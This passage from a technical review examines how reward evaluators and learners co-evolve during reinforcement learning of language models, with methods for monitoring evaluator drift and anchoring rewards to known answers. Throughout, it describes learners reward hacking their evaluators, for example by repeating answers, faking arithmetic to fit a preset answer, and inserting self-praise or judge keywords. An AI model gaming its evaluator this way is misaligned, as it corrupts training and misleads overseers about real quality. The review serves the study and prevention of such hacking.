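| 5 | 0.66 | 2.6% | 0.68 |
| 6, first with the updated copy | 0.50 | 23.9% | 0.66 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 28.6% | 0.46 |

Most of the fall in average reward came from the learner, although the timing suggested that the updated evaluator was the cause. Many more tools were failing the structural check because the description named a function that the code didn't contain, or listed the wrong inputs. A tool that fails this check scores zero without reaching the evaluator. Tools that did reach the evaluator earned almost as much as before. If the failure rate had stayed at 2.6%, the average reward at step 6 would have been about 0.64.

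Tam and colleagues traced the mismatched names partly to a third model, a frozen judge of code quality, which only halved its score for a fault that the structural check treated as fatal. They changed the judge's score for that fault to zero and recommended logging each kind of structural failure separately, because the average reward had looked healthy up to step 5.

At step 7, dividing the average reward by the share of tools that passed gives 0.46 for those tools, down from 0.66 at step 6. The evaluator's weights were the same in both steps, so they can't explain this fall. The tools may have become worse in ways the structural check missed, or the questions may have been harder. The small fall from 0.68 to 0.66 at step 6 doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect either, because the tools had also changed. Giving both copies of the evaluator the same saved tools would have tested that effect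 directly.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a monitor based on that idea for commercial products that a language model grades continuously. The grader regularly rescores a fixed set of items with human labels. Changes in the product can't affect those items, so if the gap between the grader's scores and the human labels changes, the grader has changed. Separate tests check whether the grader has become more lenient or harsher. When the product's scores trigger an alarm, the monitor waits for a preset number of further items before attributing the alarm to the product, in case the human-labeled items reveal a change in the grader.

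Li's monitor uses a test that accumulates evidence over time and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks the results. It correctly identified a switch to a different grading model in all 60 runs and a change to stricter grading instructions in 110 of 120 runs. The usual alternative, a standard significance test repeated after every new item, raised false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Developers who repeat a standard test on an evaluator at every checkpoint face the same risk.

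In a training loop, the fixed items isolate the evaluator only if neither model trains on them and the evaluator takes only text as input. Huang and colleagues' reward model doesn't meet the second condition because it also takes the learner's hidden states as input. With a live evaluator, the test can show that judgments have changed but can't attribute the change to a separate model.

An evaluator can keep a steady accuracy on fixed items and still judge the learner's current answers poorly. Hong and colleagues' evaluator in *Cooper* stayed steady on a fixed benchmark, which rules out some kinds of decline but not staleness. *Checking the Checkers* reports that one evaluator without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once the model writing them had become stronger, at which point its J could be no higher than 0.17. The same evaluator rejected 49% of correct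 answers to the hardest quarter of problems and under 1% to the easiest quarter, so its overall accuracy also depends on the mix of problems. In a small experiment with *RL Tango*, even a frozen evaluator's measured accuracy shifted as the learner's answers changed.

Some warning signs appear in the learner. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) tracks two measures in a programming model that also trains on judging tasks, some of which need only a one-token reply. The measures are the KL divergence from the original model and the average length of the solutions. A sudden drop in length suggests that the short judging replies are changing how the model writes code. Both measures can prompt a check before the reward shows any problem, though neither proves that quality has fallen.

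### A monitoring procedure

Four checks, run at each evaluator update, cover most of these cases.

1. **Fixed test set.** The evaluator scores a few hundred answers with trusted labels, which neither model ever trains on. The developer records the mean score, the rank correlation with the initial scores, and the shares of right and wrong answers accepted, separately for easy and hard problems. With 200 wrong answers, a 10% acceptance rate has a standard error of about two points, so small changes may be noise.
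2. **Outside measure.** An answer key, a proof checker or human raters assess a sample of the learner's current answers. If the reward rises and this measure doesn't, the learner is hacking the evaluator or the evaluator has drifted, and the fixed test set helps to tell which. If both this measure and the reward fall while the fixed set holds steady, the learner is the likelier cause.
3. **Verdict balance.** The developer compares the share of current answers that the evaluator accepts with the share that the outside measure finds correct. Acceptance of 2% when 30% are correct suggests a collapse towards "wrong", and acceptance of 98% suggests a collapse towards "right".
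4. **Disagreement with an old copy.** A saved evaluator judges the same current answers as the new one, and people label the cases where the verdicts differ. If the two disagree on 60 answers out of 1,000 and the new one is right on 40 of those, it is two percentage points more accurate on the full thousand. Mistakes that both copies make never appear among the disagreements, so people should also label a random sample of the answers on which they agree.

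## Tying the evaluator to answers known to be correct

The checks in that procedure can reveal a failing evaluator but can't repair it, because neither model trains on the results. During training, developers can also show known correct answers to the evaluator, use them to label the evaluator's training data, or add a score based on them to the learner's reward.

### A reward from one word

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* presents RLME, a method that starts without any known answers. The learner's reward is the log-probability that the evaluator assigns to "Yes" when asked "Is the answer correct?" The learner, Qwen3-4B-Base, writes six solutions to each GSM8K question. The evaluator receives the question, the solution and the final number, which a simple program extracts from the solution.

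In the main experiment, which used a live evaluator, the learner's accuracy rose quickly from about 30% to over 90%, closely tracking that of a learner rewarded for matching the true answers. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the evaluator worked about as well. With frozen evaluators from two other model families, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, accuracy peaked and then declined.

The researchers then kept training the live version long after accuracy levelled off. The reward kept rising while accuracy dropped sharply. The solutions had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or supporting it with phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery. The learner wrote the answer 12 before doing any work, gave the total so far as $18, and then calculated 18 −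 18 + 12 = 12.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed how reward and accuracy can separate like this. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers it accepts, and q is the share of those that are wrong, accuracy is p(1 − q). When p rises from 80% to 90% and q from 5% to 20%, the reward improves and accuracy falls from 76% to 72%. They show that q grows whenever

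leakage + qD > 0

D measures how differently training pushes the weights towards accepted errors and towards right answers, and it is never negative. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour right answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over right answers, and negative if they favour right answers over accepted errors. While accepted errors are rare, a negative leakage term can keep them rare. Once they are common, the second term is larger and they tend to spread faster. This fits RLME's long run of good results and the steep fall that followed, although RLME's evaluator gave graded scores and changed during training.

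### Why more evaluators didn't help

Next, the RLME researchers averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators: the live one and one frozen model each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed as before.

Averaging logarithms gives a single low probability a lot of influence. If three evaluators assign "Yes" a probability of 99% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the average is the same as if all four had assigned it 31%. An honest solution that all four gave 80% would score much higher. A trick that worked on only three of the evaluators would therefore probably have scored lower than honest solutions, so the learner seems to have found tricks that worked on nearly all of them. As with the wrong labels that Wilson and colleagues studied, averaging removes errors that point in different directions but leaves shared errors in place.

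Moya and colleagues prove a more general limit. Suppose a verifier accepts ten answers. Whether all ten are right or three are wrong, the verdicts, rewards, gradients and resulting weights are the same, so nothing calculated from the training record can distinguish the two cases. Therefore, no method based on that record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing right answers, because the answers it suppresses might be the right ones. A KL penalty has the same limitation.

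This argument treats a panel of evaluators as one verifier unless the developer has an independent reason to trust one of its members. The proof allows for any pattern of errors, but developers usually know something about the task. For instance, they know that repeating an answer doesn't make it true, and a rule against repetition would use that knowledge.

Checking some accepted answers against the truth can reveal errors that the verifier missed. Moya and colleagues used these checks to calculate a correction to each update. If the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward, it makes accepted errors less likely and right answers more likely. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the verifier's reward rose, and the correction reversed the decline.

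### Why one known answer in a hundred was enough

RLME tests a simpler kind of audit, in which the evaluator's prompt includes the correct number for 10% of the training questions. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. With 1%, or about one of the 96 questions in each update, it slipped only slightly.

The researchers suggest that the known answers keep the evaluator's standard of correctness from drifting. But RLME never rewards the evaluator for a correct verdict, and its weights change only because it shares them with the learner. The effect of the known answers on the learner's reward may be enough to explain the result. The learner can't tell which questions have a known answer, so a trick that earns a little reward on 99 questions risks losing much more on the one whose answer is known. Repeating the experiment with a frozen evaluator would distinguish between the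 two explanations.

The loss is heavy because of how RLME calculates rewards. A log-probability has no lower limit. It is −0.01 when the evaluator gives "Yes" a probability of 99%, and −6.9 at 0.1%. Unlike standard GRPO, RLME doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, so large differences stay large. On a question without a known answer, solutions scoring between 95% and 99% differ in reward by only 0.04. On a question with a known answer, right and wrong solutions could differ by 6.9, about 170 times as much. With standard GRPO, the one question with a known answer would have only about 1% of the influence on the update.

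A rough calculation shows how many known answers the learner needs before a trick stops paying. Let g be what the trick gains over honest work on a question without a known answer, and L what it loses on a question with one. The trick stops paying once the share of questions with known answers exceeds

g ÷ (g + L)

Like the loop-gain threshold, this depends on how strongly the loop rewards the error. In the made-up cases below, the trick always gives a wrong answer and scores 99% when the evaluator has no known answer. When the evaluator has one, it gives "Yes" a probability of 99% for right solutions and 0.1% for wrong ones.

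| Problems | "Yes" for honest work, no known answer | Honest work that is right | Share needed with log-probability reward | Share needed with plain probability as reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 95% | 0.6% | 4% |
| Medium | 80% | 70% | 4% | 22% |
| Hard | 50% | 30% | 25% | 62% |

GSM8K resembles the first row because the learner soon answered more than 90% of its problems correctly. On hard problems, the trick gains more because the evaluator is less confident in honest work, and it loses less because honest work is also often wrong. Knowing the correct answer to one problem in a hundred would then be far from enough.

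The known answers also have to expose the trick while the learner still writes some good solutions, because the advantages are close to zero when all six solutions to a question are wrong. At 90% accuracy, about 47% of questions will have both right and wrong solutions among the six, but at 2% accuracy only 11% will. Known answers may therefore be better at preventing a trick from spreading than at removing one that has already become dominant.

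This approach also depends on the learner treating labelled and unlabelled questions alike. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which trains small models to write code, reports that reward hacking sometimes persisted on unlabelled data even when the labelled data gave reasonable signals. This could happen if the two sets differ noticeably, because the learner could then solve the tasks in one and exploit the judge on the other. The researchers tried asking for full reasoning and giving no judge reward to programs shorter than four lines. These changes occasionally drove all rewards to zero and caused a collapse, and they lowered performance in runs that hadn't shown hacking.

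Known answers can do harm if the learner sees them, because it may rely on them instead of its own reasoning. In another RLME experiment, the learner's prompt included the true answer during training and a random one during testing. One test question asked for a program's total downloads over three months. The learner correctly calculated 60 + 180 + 126 = 366, but the prompt gave the answer as 540, so it changed the third month's figure to 300. Some learners had been rewarded for giving the true answer, and others for getting a "Yes" when the evaluator was asked "Is the answer correct?" Both kinds came to rely heavily on the supplied number. The researchers then asked the evaluator whether the solution led logically from the question to an answer, even if that answer didn't match the supplied one. A learner rewarded on this basis got over 80% right in the same test.

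### Retraining the evaluator on known answers

In RLME the known answers affect only the learner's reward. Cooper, the method of Hong and colleagues, also uses them to retrain the evaluator at every step. Its reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and started from 58,700 solutions on which a rule-based checker and a language-model judge had agreed. The learner, which has 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, writes 16 solutions to each problem and updates on the reward model's scores, which range from 0 to 1. The reward model's own update then takes three steps:

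1. The checker finds solutions whose final answer matches the reference, and the algorithm picks one of them at random as the good example.
2. An assistant model, which is a copy of the original learner, rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer. If the checker accepts the rewritten version, the assistant tries again.
3. The reward model trains to score the good example above the rewritten one, with the same loss as InstructGPT's reward model. If step 1 or 2 produces no usable pair, it skips the problem.

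The rewritten solution should be similar to the original in length and presentation, so that the reward model has to distinguish the two by whether the answer is right.

The checker is strict. Hong and colleagues compared it with a 4-billion-parameter language-model judge on 549 right solutions and 549 wrong ones.

| | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 345 | 543 |
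| Wrong solutions accepted | 15 | 58 |
| Precision: share of accepted solutions that are right | 96% | 90% |
| Recall: share of right solutions accepted | 63% | 99% |

The judge is more accurate overall, but the checker is the better source of good examples. Each wrong solution accepted in step 1 trains the reward model to score an error more highly, which encourages the learner to repeat it. Missing a correct solution usually does no harm, because the method needs only one good example per problem. If eight of the 16 solutions are correct and the checker misses each independently with a probability of 37%, it misses all eight in fewer than one in a thousand problems. The risk is higher if the checker can't parse a particular answer format, because its misses are then correlated.

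Low recall would do more damage if the checker's rejected solutions were used as bad examples. Of the 738 solutions it rejected, 204 were correct, so more than a quarter of the bad examples would be mislabeled. Cooper avoids this by making its bad examples from accepted solutions. Recall also matters when the checker supplies the learner's reward directly, because every correct solution it rejects then gets a reward of zero.

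The 96% precision depends on having equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. The checker accepted 2.7% of the wrong ones. If the learner were right only 10% of the time and the checker's error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to 72%. Cooper's labels are therefore likely to be least reliable on the hardest problems.

#### What Cooper gained

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, recalculated from the individual scores.

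| Learner's reward | Qwen, 1.5 billion | Llama, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 54.6% | 38.5% |
| Rule-based checker | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.0% | 42.7% |

For Qwen trained with the fixed reward model, Hong and colleagues print an average of 38.91%, but the five scores in that row average 29.17%. Qwen's average therefore fell about 25 points from its starting point when calculated from the five scores, compared with 16 when using the printed averages. They also describe accuracy on MATH-500 falling from 58% to below 52% around step 120 of training, while their results table gives 29.7%. These two figures may come from different points in the run. The Llama row is consistent and also shows a large fall, so the fixed reward model clearly did harm, but how much it harmed Qwen is uncertain.

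Cooper beat the checker by 0.54 points with Qwen and 0.50 with Llama. Gains this small could come from differences between training runs. The tests averaged eight answers per problem, but that reduces only sampling noise. When the researchers rounded Cooper's scores to 0 or 1, like the checker's, the Qwen gain shrank to 0.38. On problems that all have known answers, Cooper's main achievement is making a learned reward about as safe as a rule-based one.

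The reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark started at 89.4% and stayed near 89.7%, so retraining hardly improved it as a general verifier. Retraining probably helped by correcting the reward model's mistakes on the learner's current answers, which the benchmark doesn't cover. Consistent with this, training rewards jumped to nearly 1.0 with the fixed reward model but stayed around 0.5 with Cooper.

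Cooper's fixed reward model failed even though it had the reference answer for every problem, whereas RLME's evaluator needed reference answers for only 1% of problems. Comparing the learner's answer with the reference was easier in RLME because the answers were whole numbers and a program had already extracted the learner's answer. Cooper's reward model had to find the answer in the full solution and decide whether it matched. That decision is even harder for proofs or longer written answers, and a learner has more opportunities to exploit it.

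### Adding a rule-based share to the reward

A developer can also leave the evaluator unchanged and add a rule-based score to the learner's reward. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained models to predict what a computer environment returns after an action, such as the text a terminal shows after a command. A language-model judge scored each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including factual accuracy and format, for a total between 5 and 25. For some of the data, a program also checked the prediction and awarded 0 or 25. The Qwen team combined the judge's score and the program's in a ratio of 9 to 1.

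The learner began inserting self-praise into what was supposed to be terminal output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", or repeating key terms from the judge's instructions. The team credits the rule-based share of the scoring with counteracting this, because praise can't change the result of a programmed check.

The size of that share matters, though. If the ratio is a weighting within each reward, failing the program's check lowers the reward by 2.5 points. Praise that raises each of the judge's five scores by one point adds 4.5, so it would still increase the total reward when the check catches it. The check removes the incentive only if praise raises each score by less than about 0.56, and it does nothing on data without a checking program. The team also used two other measures, which may have provided much of the protection. The judge required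 predictable content to match the true output exactly, so praise there earned nothing, and a filter hid the learner's reasoning from the judge.

*RL Tango*'s weighting is nearly the reverse, and Damani and colleagues' multiplied reward is stricter again.

The Qwen team also tried asking the judge whether a prediction could have come from the real environment, but training barely converged. The team found that the judge rejected too many good predictions, and that when a prediction was almost identical to the true output, choosing between them was nearly arbitrary. In a second alternative, the team showed the judge the true output and asked whether the new prediction or the original model's was closer to it. Training converged slowly because the verdicts were sparse and unstable when both predictions were plausible. Known answers therefore help only if the evaluator is asked a question it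 can settle clearly.

A mixed reward can also give the learner conflicting incentives. In the last RLME experiment, the learner answered questions about passages of text. One version was rewarded only for matching the known answer, while the other was also rewarded for relying on the passage, even where the passage contradicted common knowledge.

| Reward | Eight reading datasets, average | Passages with altered facts |
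|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 32.8% | 28.2% |
| Known answers | 62.1% | 61.8% |
| Known answers plus evaluator | 57.0% | 70.4% |

The evaluator's share improved faithfulness to altered passages, which weren't in the training data. Almost two-thirds of the loss on the reading datasets came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%, below the original model's 33.3%. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, so a reward for using only what the passage supplies may have discouraged answers the learner had to calculate. The 26-point fall is too large to be sampling noise, even with only 100 test questions per dataset.

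### From checkable to open-ended work

Most open-ended requests have no known correct answer to train an evaluator on. For these, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from 2025, acted as its own critic. The critic first learned to judge from preference data, and during reinforcement learning it compared pairs of the model's answers against written criteria. Meanwhile, Moonshot kept updating the critic on the model's current answers to tasks with verifiable rewards, such as mathematics problems. Moonshot intended better judgment on those tasks to carry over to creative writing and advice. Kimi K2's published scores are for the finished model, so they can't show how much this updating contributed.

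Some of that carry-over is plausible. If the critic overrates confident closing lines, wrong mathematics solutions that end confidently will reveal this, and correcting it could also improve the critic's judgment of essays. Other skills seem less likely to transfer. For example, spotting a dropped minus sign won't help the critic choose between two letters of condolence.

Known answers also can't correct a bias that the written criteria create. Kimi K2's criteria ban opening compliments and sentences that explain why the response is good, which guards against self-praise. They also penalise disclaimers and favour a single clear answer, and the developers acknowledge that this may lead the model to overstate its certainty. Mathematics problems usually have a single clear answer, so training on them does little to make the critic reward caution.

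Older measurements show that a model's skill at judging can differ greatly between subjects. *JudgeBench* (2024) had models pick the correct response from a pair, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 75% on mathematics pairs but only 51% on knowledge pairs, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more even, at 66% and 62%. Current models are much stronger, but these results are a reason not to infer skill at judging one subject from skill at judging another. The study also found that a model's ability to judge answers to a problem was closely related to its ability to solve it. Practice at judging mathematics wouldn't teach a model the facts it needs to judge knowledge questions.

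Training on checkable tasks may also transfer less well to open-ended tasks than the reverse. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that learners trained on chat prompts with a reward model improved at mathematics almost as much as learners trained on mathematics with a verifier. Verifier rewards, however, brought limited gains on open-ended tasks, whichever prompts the learners trained on. These results are about answering, not judging, but they may be relevant to Kimi K2, whose critic and learner are the same model. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested written instructions for evaluators and found that their benefit in a new subject depended strongly on how well that subject matched the original one. A single set of instructions written for several subjects helped stronger models but not Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

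Moonshot extended the approach in its next model. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes generative evaluators that supplement verified rewards in chat, coding and search. A rule determines whether the task succeeded, and the evaluators assess qualities such as relevance and level of detail. To limit reward hacking, the developers use several alternative sets of criteria. Using several sets could expose a trick that satisfies only one, but a weakness in the evaluator itself would affect its judgments under all of them, as the averaged evaluators in RLME illustrate.

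Another option is to look for reliable signals within open-ended work. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) compares answers in pairs and changes the grading criteria in stages during training. It reports that this gives a high-precision signal and reduces reward hacking. This fits Cooper's approach of using a few trustworthy labels rather than many doubtful ones.

Researchers could test Kimi K2's premise directly by updating a critic on mathematics alone and comparing its rankings of pairs of essays with human rankings before and after. The pairs should include some in which one essay contains a logical error and others in which the essays differ only in style. If the critic improved only on the pairs with a logical error, it would have become better at finding mistakes, but its judgment of style would still need human labels.

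## Slowing or freezing part of the evaluator

Where known answers are scarce, developers can instead limit how quickly the learner's latest errors reach the evaluator. If the evaluator changes much more slowly than the learner, the learner trains against a nearly fixed target. Heusel and colleagues' two time-scale theorem also has the two models learn at different speeds, but its learner is the slower one. A slow evaluator matters most when developers build it from the learner itself. A trick that spreads through the learner's answers in 20 steps then gets little reward until the evaluator has absorbed the same change, and training may have removed the trick by then.

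### A copy that trails the learner

A common slow evaluator is a second copy of the learner whose weights follow an exponential moving average. After each step,

new copy = m × old copy + (1 − m) × learner

where m, the decay, is slightly below 1. Suppose one of the learner's weights jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. With a decay of 0.99, the copy's weight is 0.01 after one step and 0.02 after two. It reaches 0.5 after about 69 steps, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is 0.5.

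| Decay | Steps to absorb half of a lasting change | Share absorbed of a slip that lasts ten steps | Steps behind a steadily changing learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 65% | 9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 10% | 99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1% | 999 |

The last two columns show the drawback of updating the evaluator slowly. A slow copy is less affected by brief errors, but it also lags behind recent progress, and any bad habit it picks up is just as slow to fade. The figures describe only the weights, and a model's judgments can change abruptly when its weights have moved partway.

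In a well-known precedent from reinforcement learning, Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network in 2015 to play Atari games by estimating the future reward of each action. The network learned by moving each estimate towards a target based on an estimate made a moment later in the game. If the same network makes both estimates, every update also shifts the target. Mnih and colleagues therefore took the later estimate from a separate copy of the network, called the target network, which they held fixed between infrequent updates.

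### Votes from a slow copy

In *Co-rewarding*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used majority voting with a slow copy of the learner, whose weights are a moving average of the learner's. For each problem, the copy generates eight answers, and the most common one becomes the label. The learner also generates eight answers and receives a reward for each one that matches the label. The decay of the moving average rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training, so the copy changes fastest at the start.

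If the learner starts answering 0 to everything, ordinary voting would reward it in full, but here it earns nothing while the copy still votes for something else. As long as some of the learner's answers match the copy's, training pushes the learner back towards the copy's answers.

The researchers tracked label accuracy while training Qwen3 models on the DAPO problems. Under ordinary voting, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed to near zero. With a frozen copy, it stayed flat, at about 25% for the 4-billion-parameter model. With the slow copy, it rose steadily. Freezing the copy therefore prevented the collapse, but the labels improved only when the copy could learn. The table gives the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

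| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner's current votes | 78.6% | 91.7% | 50.0% | 11.3% |
| Votes of a frozen copy | 78.0% | 88.4% | 51.7% | 15.9% |
| Votes of the slow copy | 80.6% | 94.0% | 54.4% | 16.4% |
| Known answers | 86.6% | 87.2% | 61.8% | 24.6% |

The results in the first row look healthy, probably because they come from before the collapse. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH-500 was 73.4% before the collapse and 2.8% after it. Training with known answers still gave much better results than training with the slow copy on every benchmark except GSM8K, the easiest of the four.

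These runs lasted at most about 330 steps. Under the stated schedule, the original weights still make up about a fifth of the copy after 300 steps, and the copy replaces only about 9% of its weights' value in the last 100. The evaluator was therefore nearly frozen late in training, so the stability there is weak evidence of what would happen over several thousand steps with a copy that kept changing.

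*M-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar method with a typical decay of 0.99. It derives feedback from the answers of both the slow copy and the current learner, so the learner still has some direct influence over its own reward.

### How often to refresh the copy

A developer can also freeze the copy completely and replace it with the current learner every so often, as Mnih and colleagues did. Guo, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared schedules for this replacement in *When Should the Teacher Move?*, using chemistry questions and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Their copy reads the learner's answer together with feedback on it, and the learner trains to match the copy's probabilities for each next token. Although this copy doesn't give scores, the timing problem is the same because the copy comes from the learner it trains.

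| When the copy changes | Accuracy after 100 steps | Accuracy after 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every 2 steps | 22.5% | |
| Every 3 to 20 steps (six schedules) | 59.6% to 67.3% | |
| Every 50 steps | 75.5% | 0% |
| Never | 69.7% | |
| Moving average, decay 0.96 | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| Only when the learner has improved | | 80.6% |

With a refresh at every step, the learner's answers grew past 8,000 tokens by step 10, and the run ended at step 16 without a test score.

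Guo and colleagues argue that the copy helps because it is completely frozen between refreshes, not because it is old. A moving average with a decay of 0.96 trails the learner by 24 steps, about the average age of a copy replaced every 50 steps, but it did worse. The evidence is thin, though. In a 100-step run, a 50-step schedule makes only one refresh that can affect later training. Performance also did not improve steadily as the gap lengthened across the six schedules between 3 and 20 steps, and all six did worse than never refreshing.

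The refresh schedule that performed best at 100 steps collapsed at step 189 of the longer run. According to the researchers, a refresh can happen while the learner is temporarily drifting. The copy then takes on all of the drift and trains the learner to keep it. A moving average takes on only a fraction of the drift at each update, but it keeps adding more. The learner trained with a moving average peaked at 79.8% and then fell to 71.3%.

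To address this, they refresh the copy only when a minimum number of steps has passed, the average training reward has risen since the last refresh, and the longest recent answers are not too long compared with the average. This version refreshed the copy three times in 300 steps, while the fixed schedule refreshed it six times.

The second condition is only as reliable as the reward. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, the majority-vote reward jumped at the moment of collapse, so a rule that requires a higher reward could have triggered a refresh just then. The rule is safer with a reward that the learner can't raise just by giving more consistent answers.

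### A frozen judge with changing criteria

An evaluator can also have one part that learns and another that never changes. In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained one 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write both answers and weighted grading criteria. A frozen 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores each answer against those criteria, from 0 to 1.

Training switches between two phases every 50 steps:

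1. **Answers.** The model writes one set of criteria and eight answers for each question. The judge scores the answers, and GRPO updates the model.
2. **Criteria.** The algorithm pairs a current answer with one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier, and labels the current one as better. The model writes several sets of criteria from the question alone, and the judge scores both answers under each set.

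In the second phase, a set of criteria earns

reward = 0.7 × (later answer's score − earlier answer's score) + 0.3 × format

where format is 1 if the criteria follow the required layout and 0 otherwise. Well-formed criteria that give the later answer 0.9 and the earlier one 0.4 earn 0.65. If both answers score 0.8, the criteria earn only 0.3.

The score difference replaces a term that Li and colleagues derived by treating the criteria as the hidden reason for a preference. In their derivation, the reward is the log of the Bradley-Terry probability of the labelled order, minus a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

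The paper describes the criteria writer as fixed during the answer phase. But in the main version both roles share the same weights, so training the model to answer can also change the criteria it writes, unless a saved copy of the model writes them.

Training made the criteria more concrete. When a question asked for the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained model listed five equally weighted checks, such as whether the answer applied the perimeter formula correctly. The trained model put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A small judge can look for a number much more reliably than it can check a derivation. But if the model had worked out the wrong area, the judge would have rewarded that number just as reliably. Freezing the judge prevents drift in how the criteria are applied, but it doesn't protect against mistakes in the criteria.

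#### The main comparison

The researchers compared several sources of reward for the same 8-billion-parameter learner. RewardBench 2 measures how often an evaluator prefers the better answer. The last column is recalculated from the individual scores.

| Source of the learner's reward | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 | Learner's average, 12 benchmarks | Average without the two coding benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
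| EvoLM | 46.0% | 69.3% | 67.7% |
| Criteria from GPT-4.1 | 36.6% | 66.7% | 67.7% |
| Criteria from the untrained Qwen3 model | 26.2% | 67.5% | 67.8% |
| Skywork, a scalar reward model | 86.4% | 59.7% | 60.2% |

The scalar reward model was by far the most accurate evaluator on the fixed test, but it produced the weakest learner. Li and colleagues attribute this to overoptimisation, which is plausible because fixed test sets predicted hacking poorly in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

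EvoLM's lead over the other written criteria comes entirely from coding. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems, its learner scored 86.2%, against 58.7% with GPT-4.1's criteria and 73.7% with the untrained model's. Scores on this benchmark ranged from 72% to 89% across the researchers' other trials of the method, with no clear pattern, so a lead in one run is weak evidence. When the researchers repeated the method with a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the learner averaged 64.0%, against 63.9% with an untrained model's criteria.

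#### How often to switch, and whether to share weights

Li and colleagues also varied the length of each phase.

| Steps in each phase | Learner's average |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.9% |
| 10 | 68.5% |
| 20 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 69.3% |
| 100 | 68.7% |

Their explanation is that very short phases give neither role time to settle, while long ones leave the criteria out of date. The results fit this explanation, but they span only 1.4 points, and the swings in coding scores could account for much of that range. The lack of any collapse, even with a switch every two steps, is more striking. Guo and colleagues' learner collapsed when they refreshed its copy that often. EvoLM's frozen judge may explain the difference, since that part of the evaluator can't change with the learner, but the two training methods also differ in many other ways.

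Using separate models for the two roles left the learner's average unchanged at 69.3% and made the criteria slightly more accurate on RewardBench 2, at 48.4%. The researchers suspect that a shared model tends to write criteria that its own answers already satisfy, but this didn't noticeably harm the learner.

Another trial raises doubts about how much the criteria matter. It had no format reward and used a simple right-or-wrong reward instead of the score difference. After 1,000 steps, only 23% of the criteria still had a valid layout, yet the learner averaged 69.5%, slightly higher than in the main version.

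### When "later" stands for "better"

EvoLM's criteria phase uses no answer key or human labels. Instead, it assumes the learner's later answers are better than its earlier ones and labels them that way. If the learner gets worse, its worse answers are labeled as better and become the new standard.

Suppose that between steps 100 and 150, the share of correct answers falls from 60% to 50%, while the share that end with a summary rises from 20% to 70%. On average, later answers then score 0.10 lower than earlier ones on a criterion that checks correctness, and 0.50 higher on one that checks for a closing summary. With a valid format, the correctness criterion gets a reward of 0.23 and the summary criterion gets 0.65, so training favours the summary criterion. The learner then gets more reward for summaries and writes more of them, which makes the contrast even clearer in the next criteria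 phase.

The same can happen while the learner improves. If accuracy had risen from 60% to 70%, the correctness criterion would have scored 0.37, still far below the criterion about summaries. The labels reward whatever has changed most, which may have little to do with why the later answers are better.

Slow progress also makes individual labels unreliable. If accuracy rises from 60% to 65%, and a pair contains one correct and one incorrect answer, the later answer is correct only about 55% of the time.

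*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) retrains a scalar reward model alongside an 8-billion-parameter Llama learner. The reward model ranks the learner's answers, and the learner trains on the ranked pairs. The reward model then trains to score the updated learner's answers above those from before the update. After two updates, the learner won 54.1% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 47.2% after three updates with an unchanged reward model.

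The paper's proof that each round improves on the last assumes that the labels are unbiased, which is the point in doubt. The proof also measures improvement by the reward model's average score for ideal answers. Adding ten points to every score would raise that average without making the reward model's judgments more accurate.

In practice, Shi and colleagues rely on four safeguards:

- **Choosing a checkpoint.** The current reward model compares saved versions of the new learner with the old learner on 2,000 fixed prompts. Training continues from the version with the highest win rate, and stops if that rate is below 60%.
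- **Filtering pairs.** A pair is dropped if the current reward model scores the later answer lower than the earlier one by more than one standard deviation of its scores.
- **Starting afresh.** Each new reward model starts from the original one, so errors in its weights don't build up from round to round.
- **Keeping older labels.** The training data also include pairs that the original reward model ranked, which helps the new one retain what it knew.

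The first two safeguards use the reward model to check the labels that will retrain it, so they can miss any decline that the reward model scores as an improvement. This happened in a longer experiment with four updates.

| Update | New learner's win rate over the old one, according to the reward model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.5% | 34.7% |
| 2 | 67.3% | 41.0% |
| 3 | 65.1% | 44.9% |
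| 4 | 57.7% | 40.3% |

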